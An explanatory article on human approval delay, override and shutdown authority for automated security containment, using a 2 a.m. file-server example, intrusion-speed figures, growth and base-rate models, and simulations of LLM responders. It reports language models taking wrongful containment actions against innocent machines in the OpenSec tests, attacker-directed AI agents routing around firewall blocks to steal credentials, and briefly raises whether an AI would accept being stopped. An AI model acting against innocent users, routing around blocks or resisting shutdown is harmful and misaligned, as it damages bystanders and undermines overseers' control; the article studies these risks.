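# Human Sign-off Delay in Automated Security Response and Override Authority for Autonomous Systems

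## What sign-off delay, override and shutdown authority are

Security software that detects an intrusion can often limit it by cutting a computer off from the network, disabling an account or blocking traffic. These actions are called containment. Many organisations require a person to approve containment before the software carries it out, and the time a proposed action waits for that approval is the sign-off delay. The wait also raises questions of authority, namely who may approve or cancel an action and who may switch off the whole system.

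Suppose a company's detector flags its main file server as compromised by an intruder at 2 a.m. The response software proposes isolating the server, which means cutting every network connection except the one the security staff need to examine it. The company's rules require approval from the on-call security manager, who is asleep.

### From alert to reversal

The sequence begins with an alert when the detector picks up, say, one account rewriting thousands of files it had never opened before. The next step is triage. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of automation in running online services, defines triage as grouping related alerts into one incident, rating its severity and routing it to an owner. In security, this work usually falls to a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's alerts, often in shifts.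 A large centre has an analyst awake at 2 a.m. The company in the example has no analyst awake then, so software does the triage and sends a proposal to the manager's phone. If she approves, execution follows and the server is disconnected. Eventually there is a reversal, when somebody reconnects the server because it was clean all along or because the intruder is gone.

Standard descriptions of incident response divide this sequence into fewer stages. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), the current guidance from the US standards agency, treats response as part of an organisation's wider management of cyber risk. An earlier edition set out four phases that practitioners still use, as the university course page *Incident Response* explains. Triage and escalation belong to the "detection and analysis" phase, while isolation belongs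 to "containment, eradication and recovery". The sign-off delay falls between these two phases.

Approval and execution are separate events. *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (2026) recommends recording them separately, because a firewall error can block an action that an administrator has approved, and the failure could later be mistaken for a refusal. The distinction also matters to the manager during the incident, because if she taps "approve" and the isolation fails silently, she will go back to sleep while the intruder is still on the server.

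When execution works, it can be very fast. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes a system that disconnects a misbehaving device from a network of connected appliances and sensors and revokes the certificate it uses to log in. The response script took 466 milliseconds on average across four staged attacks on a testbed, which is a small sample. The system first required the alarm to persist for 180 seconds, so even a response with no approver can include a deliberate wait, in this case for evidence. Sign-off delay is only the part of the total delay that comes from a person's decision. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026) states that human decisions and approval workflows typically dominate total response time, though this is a remark about practice and not a measurement.

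### Two different delays

Suppose the software sends its request at 2:02 and the manager wakes, reads it and approves it at 2:41. The sign-off delay is 39 minutes. Her approval also covers machines that recently connected to the server, so the software starts isolating workstations across the company. At 2:50 she decides to stop it, but she has to find a laptop and log in, and two isolations already under way still finish. The last workstation reconnects to the network at 3:04. The stop latency, the time from a person's decision to stop a system until its effects cease, is 14 minutes.

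People call both sign-off delay and stop latency "human control", but the two are independent. A company can require an hour of deliberation before the software acts and have no quick way to halt it afterwards, or it can let the software act instantly and keep a stop that works within a second. Sign-off delay gives a person time to judge whether the alert is real, so the right amount may well be more than zero. Long stop latency has almost no benefit, except where an abrupt halt would itself cause damage.

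*Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026) describes a server that sits between a language model and a drone and checks each command before passing it on. The checks add a median of 0.12 milliseconds, which indicates how quickly the server can refuse a command but doesn't measure how long a drone already in the air takes to stop. During managed missions, the server polls the drone only about every two seconds. On real aircraft, a safety pilot held a radio kill switch that acted directly on the autopilot, bypassing both the model and the server. The paper concludes that emergency stops belong in independent mechanisms of this kind.

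### What silence means, and who has the last word

The company could instead have written a rule that the software isolates the server at 2:12 unless the manager cancels first. She would then have a ten-minute veto window, and if she slept through it, the server would go offline.

A rule that requires approval must also specify what happens when nobody answers. This timeout default can be to act, to hold, or to ask someone else, such as the manager's deputy. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for governing AI systems inside companies, lets an action continue on approval and terminates it on rejection. If the request times out, the action terminates or stays on hold, depending on the organisation's choice, but it cannot proceed without an answer. Many systems have no timeout. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) examines harnesses, the programs that run an AI model as an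 agent and carry out its commands, and four of the five tested wait indefinitely for an answer. The paper notes that a timeout ending in denial makes the decision for the person, while having no timeout stalls the work until someone answers.

Override is the power to reverse or replace a decision made by another person or system. The manager overrides the software when she reconnects a workstation it had isolated. If the detector fires again a minute later and the software isolates the same workstation again, the software has overridden her. Without a rule for this case, the cycle can keep repeating.

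Shutdown authority is the recognised right to order the system halted, and it is distinct from the technical means of halting it. A night-shift technician may hold the password that would switch the response software off, with no right to use it. The head of security may have every right and no laptop within reach. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, presses this distinction for AI systems generally: a switch is a piece of equipment, whereas stopping is a legal and institutional practice, and a good part of it consists in settling who may stop what and on which evidence. He adds that a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere. In the example, the manager might shut down the central console while programs on the individual machines carry on with the orders they already have. Open approval requests are another loose end. If she halts the software at 2:50 with a second proposal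 still on her phone, a sleepy tap at three o'clock should not set it going again, and *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* accordingly requires a stop to withdraw every open request. (Whether a capable AI system would itself accept being stopped is a further problem, with its own theory.)

### Levels of automation

Engineers developed a vocabulary for these arrangements long before security software needed it. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed a scale of ten levels, from no automation to full automation, in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely operated undersea vehicles and manipulator arms. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, reproduces a simplified version that Sheridan published in 1992. Here is that version applied to the file server.

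| Level | What the software does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the manager handles the incident alone |
| 2 | Lists every available response |
| 3 | Lists a few of them |
| 4 | Recommends isolation |
| 5 | Isolates the server once she approves |
| 6 | Isolates the server unless she vetoes within a limited time |
| 7 | Isolates it at once and always tells her |
| 8 | Isolates it and tells her only if she asks |
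| 9 | Isolates it and tells her only if its own rules call for that |
| 10 | Decides and acts on everything without regard to her |

Levels 5 and 6 are adjacent on the scale but have opposite results when the manager does not respond. If the manager is asleep at 2 a.m., the server stays connected at level 5 and is taken offline at level 6. A level 5 system that acts by default after a timeout is therefore a level 6 system for anyone who does not wake up. Sign-off delay in the strict sense occurs at level 5, where it may have no upper limit. The veto window at level 6 limits the wait. From level 7 upwards, the system does not wait, and the manager can only override it.

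Discussions of AI more often use a coarser vocabulary. With a human *in the loop*, a person must approve each action. With a human *on the loop*, a person watches and can intervene while the system acts. With a human *out of the loop*, the system acts and people hear about it afterwards or not at all. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) bases the on-the-loop arrangement on what he calls an action envelope, a class of actions that an accountable person has pre-authorised, meaning approved in advance within stated bounds.

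Mayoral-Vilches (2025) draws the line differently in *Cybersecurity AI*, counting a human as in the loop wherever a person could veto, because that possibility makes the person a working part of the decision. He is criticizing vendors who advertise "fully autonomous" hacking tools while their own staff review the output, and the criticism is fair. Ghanem's distinction is more useful for questions of timing because it separates systems that need a person's answer before acting from systems that do not. Its weakness is that a manager who is officially on the loop is in practice out of the loop if she is asleep.

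Zhao and colleagues define a system's authority by the strongest action it takes without a new human decision, rather than by its label. Using this definition, they audited 22 systems built on language models for running online services. Fourteen only gave advice, six could investigate but change nothing, and two could alter a live system, both within tight restrictions. These tools are for keeping services up rather than fighting intruders, and the audit covers only systems that researchers have evaluated, so it is at best a rough guide to what security vendors sell.

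The ten levels treat automation as one quantity, but a system may do one part of a job entirely by itself and leave another to people. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore separates four functions, each of which can have its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing the action. The company's software collects the logs, analyses them and selects isolation as the response without help. It waits for a person only before implementing the isolation.

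The manager spent part of the 39 minutes waking up and probably spent part of it on analysis, if the alert gave her only an address and a score and she had to work out what they meant. Better automation of the analysis would shorten the sign-off delay without moving any authority from her to the machine.

Authority can also pass between people and software during the night. Inagaki distinguishes sharing control, where a person and a computer work on one function at the same time, from trading it, where responsibility passes back and forth. A rule that lets software isolate servers only between midnight and six trades control on a schedule, while a timeout that gives software the decision after ten minutes without an answer trades it in response to an event. Inagaki notes that letting the computer decide when to trade control may conflict with the principle that people keep final authority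 over automation. He thinks settling the matter requires mathematical models and experiments because qualitative argument can't do it.

### Containment is itself a stop

Automated containment stops part of the business, so when it waits for human approval, the action being held back is itself a stop. Most discussions of human control concern a different situation, in which a person wants to be able to stop what a machine is doing, so holding the machine back seems cautious.

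If an intruder controls the file server, isolating it cuts him off, while leaving it connected gives him the rest of the night, which may be far longer than he needs. If the alert is false, leaving the server connected does no harm, but isolating it leaves the company's Singapore office without the files in the middle of the working day. This second mistake is wrongful containment, the containment of a machine, account or service that nobody had compromised. It can also affect defenders, as in a simulation in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) where the software isolates an engineer during an incident. Engineers use the term "safe state" for a condition in which a stopped system does no further harm, but the file server has no setting that is safe whether the alert is true or false. Even an escalator's stop button has a milder form of this problem because, as Perez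 points out, pressing it without cause can injure riders.

In the US government's catalogue of security controls, the entry *IR-4 Incident Handling* tells organisations to consider whether their need to keep operating during an incident conflicts with a capability to disable systems automatically. It leaves the choice to them, and other sources disagree on what to do. *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (2026) recommends automating responses to well-understood, high-confidence threats but asking for approval before any action that restricts access, so the manager would seemingly have to approve isolating the file server. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a design for AI agents in security operations centres, permits reversible containment once a second software component has validated it, and reserves irreversible network changes for a person. Ghanem addresses almost this exact case, and would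 let software isolate a production machine within set limits if automatic restoration exists and has been tested, but otherwise require a person's approval. *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* sorts actions by their effect on users, while *SENTINEL-RL* and Ghanem sort them by how easily they can be undone. Reversibility seems the better guide to how bad a mistake can get, although the Singapore office would still lose its morning's work if the server were reconnected at nine.

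With AI agents, the presumption is usually the opposite. An agent that asks to send a payment or delete a database is proposing to change a situation that was acceptable without the change, so an unanswered request can safely count as a no. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling what agents do as they run, recommends denial when an approval request times out. For actions the system has deferred for lack of context, it requires denial by default and does not let any timeout allow the action. Denial is a sound general rule, but there are exceptions. For example, stopping an agent halfway through moving a company's records from one system to another may be worse than letting it finish.

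Denying any action that isn't approved in time is the wrong rule, or at least a harmful one, when the agent's job is containment. Vendors and researchers now build response software on AI agents, and an agent that follows this rule will leave the file server connected until the manager wakes up, however strong the evidence of an intruder. A company that runs such a tool needs to set the timeout default separately for each class of action, because a single default would either let payments through without approval or delay containing an intruder.

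## How fast intrusions spread and how long approval takes

The harm from leaving the file server connected until the manager answers depends on how much the intruder can do in that time. A 39-minute wait hardly matters if he needs a week to find anything worth stealing, but her approval comes too late to protect the rest of the network if he needs only ten minutes.

### The intruder's clock

The usual measure of an intruder's speed is breakout time, the time from first access to movement onto another system. CrowdStrike (2026), a company that sells detection and response software, put the average for 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest case at 27 seconds. It calls this a 65 per cent increase in speed over 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. In one intrusion, data theft began within four minutes of first access.

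The average breakout time covers financially motivated criminals, so it leaves out state espionage. It presumably also leaves out intrusions that never reached a second machine, since these have no breakout time. A few slow cases can raise an average a lot, so a company can't tell from it what share of intruders would reach a second machine before the company approved a response.

The intruder also starts before the defender does. Suppose the intruder got onto the file server at 1:45 and the software sent its request at 2:02. An intruder of average speed would move on at 2:14, 29 minutes after getting in, which leaves the manager 12 minutes to respond.

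A figure from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, looks more alarming. Criminal groups often specialise, with one group breaking in and another carrying out the ransomware attack. *M-Trends 2026* reports that the median time between first access and the hand-off to the second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025 (Kutscher, 2026).

The first group now often installs the second group's malware during the initial infection, where it might once have sold the access on an underground forum. The fall from hours to seconds therefore reflects a change in how criminals do business as well as a change in speed. The second group can still take much longer than 22 seconds to begin hands-on activity. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* recounts a case in which the second group began about 70 minutes after the first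 infection, then destroyed the victim's backups and deployed ransomware.

An approval that took 39 minutes would have been in time if someone had requested it when the first malware alert appeared. Requesting it that early is difficult because the first group's malware tends to look routine, and triage may rate it low. Kutscher advises defenders to treat such alerts as signs that a second intrusion is coming.

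The hand-off pattern appeared in only 9 per cent of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, up from 4 per cent in 2022. It was more common in ransomware, where attackers got in through an earlier compromise in 30 per cent of operations, double the 2024 share.

CrowdStrike and Mandiant both sell response services, so they benefit when customers believe that every minute matters. Mandiant's figures also come from incidents serious enough for someone to commission an investigation. But the same Mandiant report contains the best evidence that a delay of minutes often doesn't matter.

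### Intrusions where minutes matter little

In Mandiant's investigations, intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days in 2025, up from 11 days in 2024. Kutscher attributes the rise to better evasion. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Korean IT workers hired under false identities. The manager's 39 minutes are about 0.2% of 14 days, so an organisation with intrusions like these would gain far more from better detection than from faster approval.

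In many cases, nobody was asked to approve a response. Help Net Security reports that only 52 per cent of the organisations first found evidence of the intrusion themselves, after a median of about nine days. The others learned of it from outside, after a median of 25 days, and had not acted on any alerts their software had raised. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Almost half of ransomware victims have data stolen*, similarly reports that nearly half of ransomware victims lose data before they detect the intruder. Containing the intruder immediately on detection could not have saved that data, though it might have prevented the later encryption.

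The minutes after detection can still matter when an intruder has gone unnoticed for a long time, because the harm may come at the end of the stay. An intruder who has spent two weeks learning the network may be ready to do the most damage on the night the alert comes.

### Attacks run by AI agents

In autumn 2026, several reports described intruders who had handed much of their work to AI agents. *AI Agents Breached an Enterprise Network in 10 Hours* (Abdullahi, 2026) covers a case from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Agents helped an intruder breach a company's network in under ten hours, which would otherwise have taken weeks.

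*AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) describes an intrusion into a healthcare organisation in Argentina by two AI agents running on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One agent chose the tasks and the other carried them out. Firewalls or access controls blocked an agent's first attempt, but 29 seconds later it was trying another route to the domain controller, the server that manages logins for the whole network. Seventeen minutes after that, it had extracted five credential hashes, which are scrambled passwords that an attacker can try to crack or reuse.

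CrowdStrike traced this attacker and three others between May and August. It could watch the agents at work because all four had left their tools in open directories, so the sample is of careless attackers and may not represent the rest.

In this case, blocking one route did not contain the intruder. If the manager must approve each block separately, an agent that changes tactics in half a minute can try dozens of routes between approvals. According to Columbus, CrowdStrike itself is moving away from breakout time as a measure, and the industry has not agreed on a replacement.

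Other reports are less alarming. People still directed most of the attacks that the vendor Rapid7 tracked, according to *Human Operators Still Drive Most of Tracked Cyberattacks*. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) concludes that the excitement about AI did not fundamentally change practical defence. Mandiant does not regard 2025 as the year in which AI directly caused breaches, but the situation changed during 2026.

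At the start of November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises on computer security, warned of a possible unprecedented rise in incidents, although experts had not yet seen exploitation increase (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). By 24 November, the agency had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It said that none of the weaknesses under attack was new and that the agents' tools gave attackers no new capabilities. The attacks had changed in speed, cost and persistence, but the agency said ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

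About a week later the agency published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The two positions are compatible, since a more capable attacker can exploit the same old unfixed weaknesses. But the later title makes "not novel" less reassuring.

An attack's speed matters more than its novelty to a company deciding how long to wait for approval. The NCSC says current attack tools are noisy and therefore easy to detect, but warns that future ones may be stealthier. Noisy attacks trigger alerts early, so a larger share of the total delay falls between the alert and the response.

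### Where the defender's minutes go

An older rule of thumb for defenders allowed one minute to detect an intrusion, ten to work out what it was and sixty to contain it. Barracuda's *Cybersecurity teams are losing the race against time* (2019) reports that only 11 per cent of 1,900 IT and security professionals surveyed for CrowdStrike said their organisations could detect an intruder within a minute. Even a team that met all three targets could contain an intruder at minute 59, about half an hour after the average breakout in 2025. The rule also has no separate allowance for approval, which is included in the time between understanding the threat and containing it, along with everything else.

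Badlani and Bansal (2026), in *Alert Fatigue Was the Old Problem. Decision Latency Is the New One*, divide the time after an alert into triage, gathering context, judging severity, escalation, approval and action. In their experience, the alert fires on time, but the response then stalls because a person has to decide. Both work in security at software companies, so their account deserves some weight, but they don't say how long any of the stages takes.

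The cited figures mostly concern investigation. Security teams work across an average of 10.9 separate consoles, and each switch adds time. In a survey of 1,450 practitioners, the average was 2,992 alerts a day, of which 63 per cent went unaddressed and so never led to a request for approval. In a randomised trial by Microsoft, 167 analysts worked with or without its AI assistant, and those with it found up to 6.5 times as many real threats per minute of work. Microsoft sells the assistant, and the trial measured how fast analysts reach a verdict, not how fast a manager authorises the response.

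Good measurements of approval time alone seem to be scarce, especially for nights and weekends, which is strange given that the industry times attackers to the second. Execution is the easiest part to time, and the half-second response in *Closing the Loop* suggests that it is seldom the bottleneck, at least where isolation works on the first attempt.

A company can measure the other parts itself if its software records when the request was ready, when it reached someone's phone, when that person opened it, when they decided and when the isolation took effect. Suppose the manager spent 14 of her 39 minutes waking up, 20 finding out what the server was doing and 5 deciding. The software had already done the triage, and she had nobody to escalate to because the company's rules named her as the approver. Without the middle timestamps, all 39 minutes would look like human judgement.

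Only the last five minutes are spent on deliberation, which is what the company wanted a person to do. A night shift would remove most of the first 14 minutes, and a clearer alert would remove much of the next 20.

### How delay becomes damage

In a simple growth model where the number of compromised machines doubles every *d* minutes, a delay of *t* minutes multiplies that number by 2^(*t*/*d*). With a doubling time of ten minutes, a half-hour delay means eight times as many compromised machines.

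Growth of this kind cannot last, because the intruder runs out of machines. If the network has *N* machines and *M*₀ of them are compromised at the start, the number after *t* minutes is

*M*(*t*) = *N* / (1 + (*N*/*M*₀ − 1) · 2^(−*t*/*d*)).

While few machines are compromised, this is almost the same as plain doubling. It then flattens out as it approaches *N*.

Suppose the company has 400 machines and only the file server is compromised when the request goes out at 2:02. The table shows how many machines are compromised when approval is given, assuming that approval stops the spread immediately.

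| Doubling time | Approved at 2:07 | Approved at 2:41 | Approved at 4:02 | Approved at 7:00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2 | 143 | 400 | 400 |
| 10 minutes | 1.4 | 14 | 364 | 400 |
| 30 minutes | 1.1 | 2.5 | 15 | 284 |

The fractions are averages over many imaginary nights. During the 39-minute wait, the company loses one or two machines if the intrusion is slow and about a third of the network if it is fast. A company therefore needs some idea of the doubling time to judge whether its sign-off delay is acceptable. It can't get this from breakout time, which measures only how long the intruder takes to make the first move to another machine.

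The number of machines lost to each extra minute of delay also changes during the night. With a ten-minute doubling time, an extra minute at 2:41 loses about one machine. At 3:28, when half the network is compromised, it loses about seven. The number then declines, and by five in the morning acting faster would save almost no machines.

In this model, with the ten-minute doubling time, cutting five minutes from the delay reduces the count at approval from 14 to about 10, whether those minutes come from waking, reading or deciding. If the manager got her context in two minutes instead of 20, the count would be about 4. The company should therefore start with the minutes that are easiest to remove, which are unlikely to be the ones she spends thinking.

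### Reaction times against worms

The model comes from epidemiology, and its classic application in network security is to worms, programs that copy themselves between machines without human help. In July 2001 the Code-Red worm infected almost 360,000 computers in fourteen hours. Moore, Shannon and colleagues asked in *Internet Quarantine* (2003) how quickly any defence would have had to react to contain it.

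Moore and colleagues describe the spread with the equation *di*/*dt* = β*i*(1 − *i*), where *i* is the infected fraction of the vulnerable computers and β is the contact rate, the average number of vulnerable computers that one infected computer finds per unit of time. Code-Red tried internet addresses at random, so with *r* attempts per second and *N* vulnerable computers among the 2³² possible addresses, β is *rN*/2³². Their values of 10 attempts per second and 360,000 vulnerable computers give a doubling time of about 14 minutes and an average of about 20 minutes for one infected computer to find its first victim.

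Their simulations compared two kinds of containment. One, blacklisting, blocks the address of each infected computer some time after its infection. It held Code-Red to 1 per cent of vulnerable computers over 24 hours if the reaction took less than 20 minutes. That threshold matches the time an infected computer needs to find a victim, because the outbreak dies out if the defence blocks each infected computer before it has infected one other on average, and keeps growing otherwise.

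Content filtering instead recognises the worm's code and blocks it everywhere. One signature stops every copy, so the defence has to react only once, and it had about two hours to do so.

The difference between blacklisting and filtering suggests that the scope of an approval can matter as much as its speed. As with blacklisting, a manager who must approve the isolation of each workstation separately has to keep up with every new infection. If she can approve one rule that blocks the attack across the company, she has to be quick only once. The sixfold difference is specific to Code-Red, however, and a human intruder who changes methods has no fixed signature to filter.

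Faster worms left less time to react. To hold the infection to 10 per cent at 100 attempts per second, blacklisting had to start within 3 minutes and filtering within 18. At 1,000 attempts per second, even filtering had to start within about 2 minutes. Moore and colleagues concluded that containment had to be automatic. They noted that administrators in the real epidemic could not routinely intervene within a day, and that most computers remained vulnerable for sixteen days.

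After four hours of unhindered spread, the simulated worm had infected 55 per cent of vulnerable computers on average, but it could reach 80 per cent in an unlucky run because a few early hits gave it a head start. Moore and colleagues therefore judged defences by the 95th percentile of their runs. They warned against relying on averages, as a company does when it sets its approval times by the average breakout.

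All these reaction times are for a defence in which every network takes part. When Moore and colleagues placed the filters only at the 100 largest networks, which covered 99.7 per cent of the paths between networks, a worm making 100 attempts per second still reached at least 18 per cent of vulnerable computers through the remaining paths, however fast the defence reacted. Companies have similar gaps. Kutscher notes that routers and remote-access devices typically lack the monitoring software installed on ordinary computers. Instant approval does not protect a machine that the response software cannot monitor or isolate.

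### Attacks that advance in jumps

Human intruders and the agents they direct pick targets rather than spreading like worms, and one target can be worth more than all the others together. Ransomware groups increasingly attack hypervisors, the programs that run many virtual machines on one physical computer. Kutscher explains that they can disable every virtual machine at once by encrypting the storage underneath. Before then, the intruder may hold only three machines, so the doubling model would give a low estimate of the damage.

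Another approach is to ask whether the attacker reaches his goal before the defender responds. In *Simulating Cyber Attacks, Defenses, and Consequences* (1999), Cohen ran millions of simulated attacks, varying the defender's detection and reaction times, the defender's strength and the type of attacker. He recorded how often attacks succeeded and what they cost. The effects of strength and time were non-linear, so halving the response time does not necessarily halve the attacker's chance of success. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions, and Cohen discusses how sensitive they are to its parameters.

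When an attack advances in jumps, the manager's delay does little harm until the intruder takes the decisive step, and approval after that may protect almost nothing. In the Argentine network, one such step was the theft of credentials from the domain controller, 17 minutes after the agent changed tactics. If the software had asked for approval to isolate the machine when the firewall first blocked the agent, a manager who needed 39 minutes would have answered more than 20 minutes after the theft.

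## What happens when containment runs without approval

If the manager's answer comes 20 minutes after the theft, the obvious remedy is to let the system act without waiting for her. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Jérémy Canale simulates what happens then. His model of a large technology company's systems, based on what Google has published about its own, had 200 staff and 343 devices. Over a simulated day and a half, he injected 73 attacks, along with innocent activity that looks like an attack, such as engineers using emergency access during an outage.

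### Faster containment of fewer attacks

A language model read each alert and returned a verdict with a confidence between 0 and 1. Canale compared three policies. Under the first, a person reviewed every alert after a delay typical of working hours. Under the second, the system immediately isolated the machine or account if the verdict was "malicious" with a confidence of at least 0.8, closed the alert if the verdict was "benign", and left the rest to a person. The third was the same as the second but required a confidence of 0.95 to isolate anything.

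Human review contained 32 attacks in a median of 28.7 minutes and required 76 reviews a day. Automatic containment at 0.8 cut the median to 8.9 minutes and the workload to 6 reviews a day, but it contained only 17 attacks. It also carried out 16 isolations a day, 2 of them wrongful.

Containment without approval acted sooner but let more attacks through. Under every policy, some attacks got through because the detectors raised alerts on only 39 of the 73. The model then missed more by closing alerts on real attacks. When Canale measured its verdicts separately, it closed every alert on 12 to 17 of the 39 detected attacks, depending on which of two models he used. Of the 76 alerts a day, 16 led to isolation and 6 to review, so if each alert had a single outcome, the model closed about 54 without human review. Most of those were false alarms, but the rest belonged to real attacks.

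The automatic policy thus let the model both isolate and dismiss, and the dismissals explain much of the loss. A company could instead let the model only isolate, and send every other alert to a person. By the same arithmetic, people would review about 60 alerts a day instead of 6. They should catch the attacks that the model would have dismissed, and the model would still contain the clearest attacks at once. The two wrongful isolations a day would remain. Canale did not test this policy. His results are strong evidence against letting a model dismiss alerts without review, but weaker evidence against letting it contain attacks without approval.

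Elsewhere in the same work, he limited a model's power to dismiss alerts. A fixed rule sent the riskiest alerts to analysts, and the model could close the others only if its confidence was at least 0.9. The better model missed none of the 25 attacks that depended on its decision in three simulated periods, but it missed 4 of 23 in three new periods.

The two medians also cover different sets of attacks, because each includes only the attacks contained under that policy. Automatic containment stopped fewer than half of the 39 detected attacks, so the median detected attack was never contained.

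Raising the threshold to 0.95 reduced the isolations to 14 a day, 1.3 of them wrongful. Over a day and a half, that is two wrongful isolations instead of three, and 19 correct ones instead of 21. One avoided mistake is too little evidence to judge the stricter policy. There is also reason to doubt the confidence figures it relies on. Canale scored them by the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth. On this measure, a perfect forecaster scores 0 and one who always answers "50 per cent" scores 0.25. The two models scored 0.25 and 0.18.

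In a simulation, researchers can try several policies on identical attacks, which no company can do with real intrusions. They cannot learn from it how often the same errors would happen in a real company. Zhao and colleagues grade evidence on automated operations by its setting, and they treat an outcome as established only if a controlled comparison on live systems measured both recovery and harm. They found two systems with the power to change a live service, and neither had evidence of that grade.

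Some of Canale's assumptions favour the human reviewer, who works office hours and is never asleep when needed. Others favour the software, since every system keeps complete logs. He argues that his good results are therefore best cases, while problems that appear even under these conditions are more credible. The dismissed attacks are one such problem. His rate of wrongful containment calls for more caution, because 49 attacks a day is far more than any real company of 200 people faces.

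### Why rare attacks produce many wrongful containments

The proportion of wrongful isolations, here two out of 16, depends on how common attacks are. If the simulated company suffered one attack a week and its harmless activity stayed the same, the software would still make about 60 wrongful isolations a month. At the simulated success rate of 17 in 73, it would contain about one real attack in that time.

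Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, explained this problem with a medical test. The test is right 99 per cent of the time, for the sick and the healthy alike, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1 per cent chance of being ill, because healthy people who test positive far outnumber sick people who do. The base-rate fallacy is judging the result by the test's accuracy without considering how rare the disease is.

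If *I* stands for an intrusion and *A* for an alarm, the probability that an alarm is real is

*P*(*I*|*A*) = *P*(*I*)·*P*(*A*|*I*) / [*P*(*I*)·*P*(*A*|*I*) + *P*(not *I*)·*P*(*A*|not *I*)].

Suppose the company with 400 machines has a detector that checks each machine once an hour, which makes 288,000 checks in a 30-day month. Suppose also that one check a month coincides with a real intrusion, the detector catches 99 per cent of intrusions, and the software isolates a machine on every alarm.

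| False alarms per check | Wrongful isolations a month | Share of isolations that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 288 | 0.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29 | 3% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3 | 26% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.3 | 77% |

Even a detector that wrongly flags a clean machine only once in a thousand checks would isolate nearly ten clean machines a day. Catching 100 per cent of intrusions instead of 99 would barely change the figures in the table. Only an extremely low false-alarm rate would improve them.

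Axelsson's example was a small office with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. Even if a detector caught both intrusions, about a third of its alarms would be false at a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 harmless events. At one in 1,000, only 2 per cent of alarms would be real. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, finds that the problem remains and that people still don't seem to understand how low the false-alarm rate must be. He adds that the data-mining detectors popular when Axelsson wrote never proved viable because they could not get the rate below about one in 1,000.

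The calculation treats each alarm as the only evidence, but a second, independent sign of intrusion would greatly improve the odds. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting for a calculated time after a signal before acting, because acting on every signal is costly when attackers are rare, and ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. In the paper's simulations, a simplified version of this rule did better than other common policies. The wait needs no approver, so low base rates are a reason to gather more evidence before containment, but a reason to involve a person only when that person can add evidence. The manager might know, for example, that a colleague planned to move thousands of files that night.

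When attacks are rare, most approval requests are false alarms, which can also wear out the approver. With 288 false alarms a month, she would reject almost every request and might stop reading them. Axelsson doubted, based on studies of operators in power stations and other plants, that people would tolerate a system in which even half the alarms were false.

### Innocent targets during a real attack

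An automated responder can correctly detect an intruder and still contain the wrong machine. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) gave four language models the tools to isolate computers, block internet domains and reset accounts, then put each through 40 simulated incidents. In each incident, an attacker sent a deceptive email, used stolen credentials, moved to another machine and tried to steal data. The models had 15 steps to investigate and respond.

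The models identified the real threat whenever they acted, but they also took at least one wrong containment action in 45 to 82.5 per cent of the incidents. Even the model that checked most often looked at trustworthy evidence about the target before only 54 per cent of its containment actions. GPT-5.2 acted earliest, at step 4 on average, and had the highest rate of incidents with an error, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 waited until about step 11 and had the lowest.

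Barnes takes the difference as a sign that Sonnet 4.5 was partly able to judge when to act. The figures give this limited support, because Sonnet 4.5 contained nothing in 37.5 per cent of incidents, which lowers its error rate. In incidents where a model did act, the share with a wrong action was 72 per cent for Sonnet 4.5, 82.5 per cent for GPT-5.2, and between these or slightly lower for the other two models. Waiting longer was associated more with acting less often than with being much more accurate.

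The models date from the beginning of 2026 or earlier, so these rates probably don't describe current models. The instructions also listed every containment tool with examples of its use, which may have encouraged the models to use them. The way of measuring still applies, because a test that only checks whether the software finds the intruder doesn't measure the harm the software does to everyone else.

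### What wrongful containment can damage

Most wrongful isolations briefly interrupt one employee's work, but an outage of a shared service is much worse. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026), a proposed framework for governing automatic defence, describes a hypothetical case that resembles the file server. An approved migration renames many files on an important server, and the security software misclassifies this as ransomware. It isolates the server, ends its users' sessions and freezes an account that the service needs, and customers lose the service.

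Another of their scenarios is a mass lockout, which can happen when the software is allowed to revoke credentials across a whole organisation. The people able to correct the error may be locked out too. Fixed rules can partly protect them. *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* describes rules that prevent the software from acting against listed addresses, which could include the responders' own machines. However, these rules also prevent the software from acting against an intruder who reaches a listed machine.

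Containment can also destroy evidence. Zhao and colleagues note that acting on a running system changes what investigators can observe later. Restarting the file server would clear its memory, where some intruders keep their tools. Isolating the server destroys less evidence because the machine keeps running.

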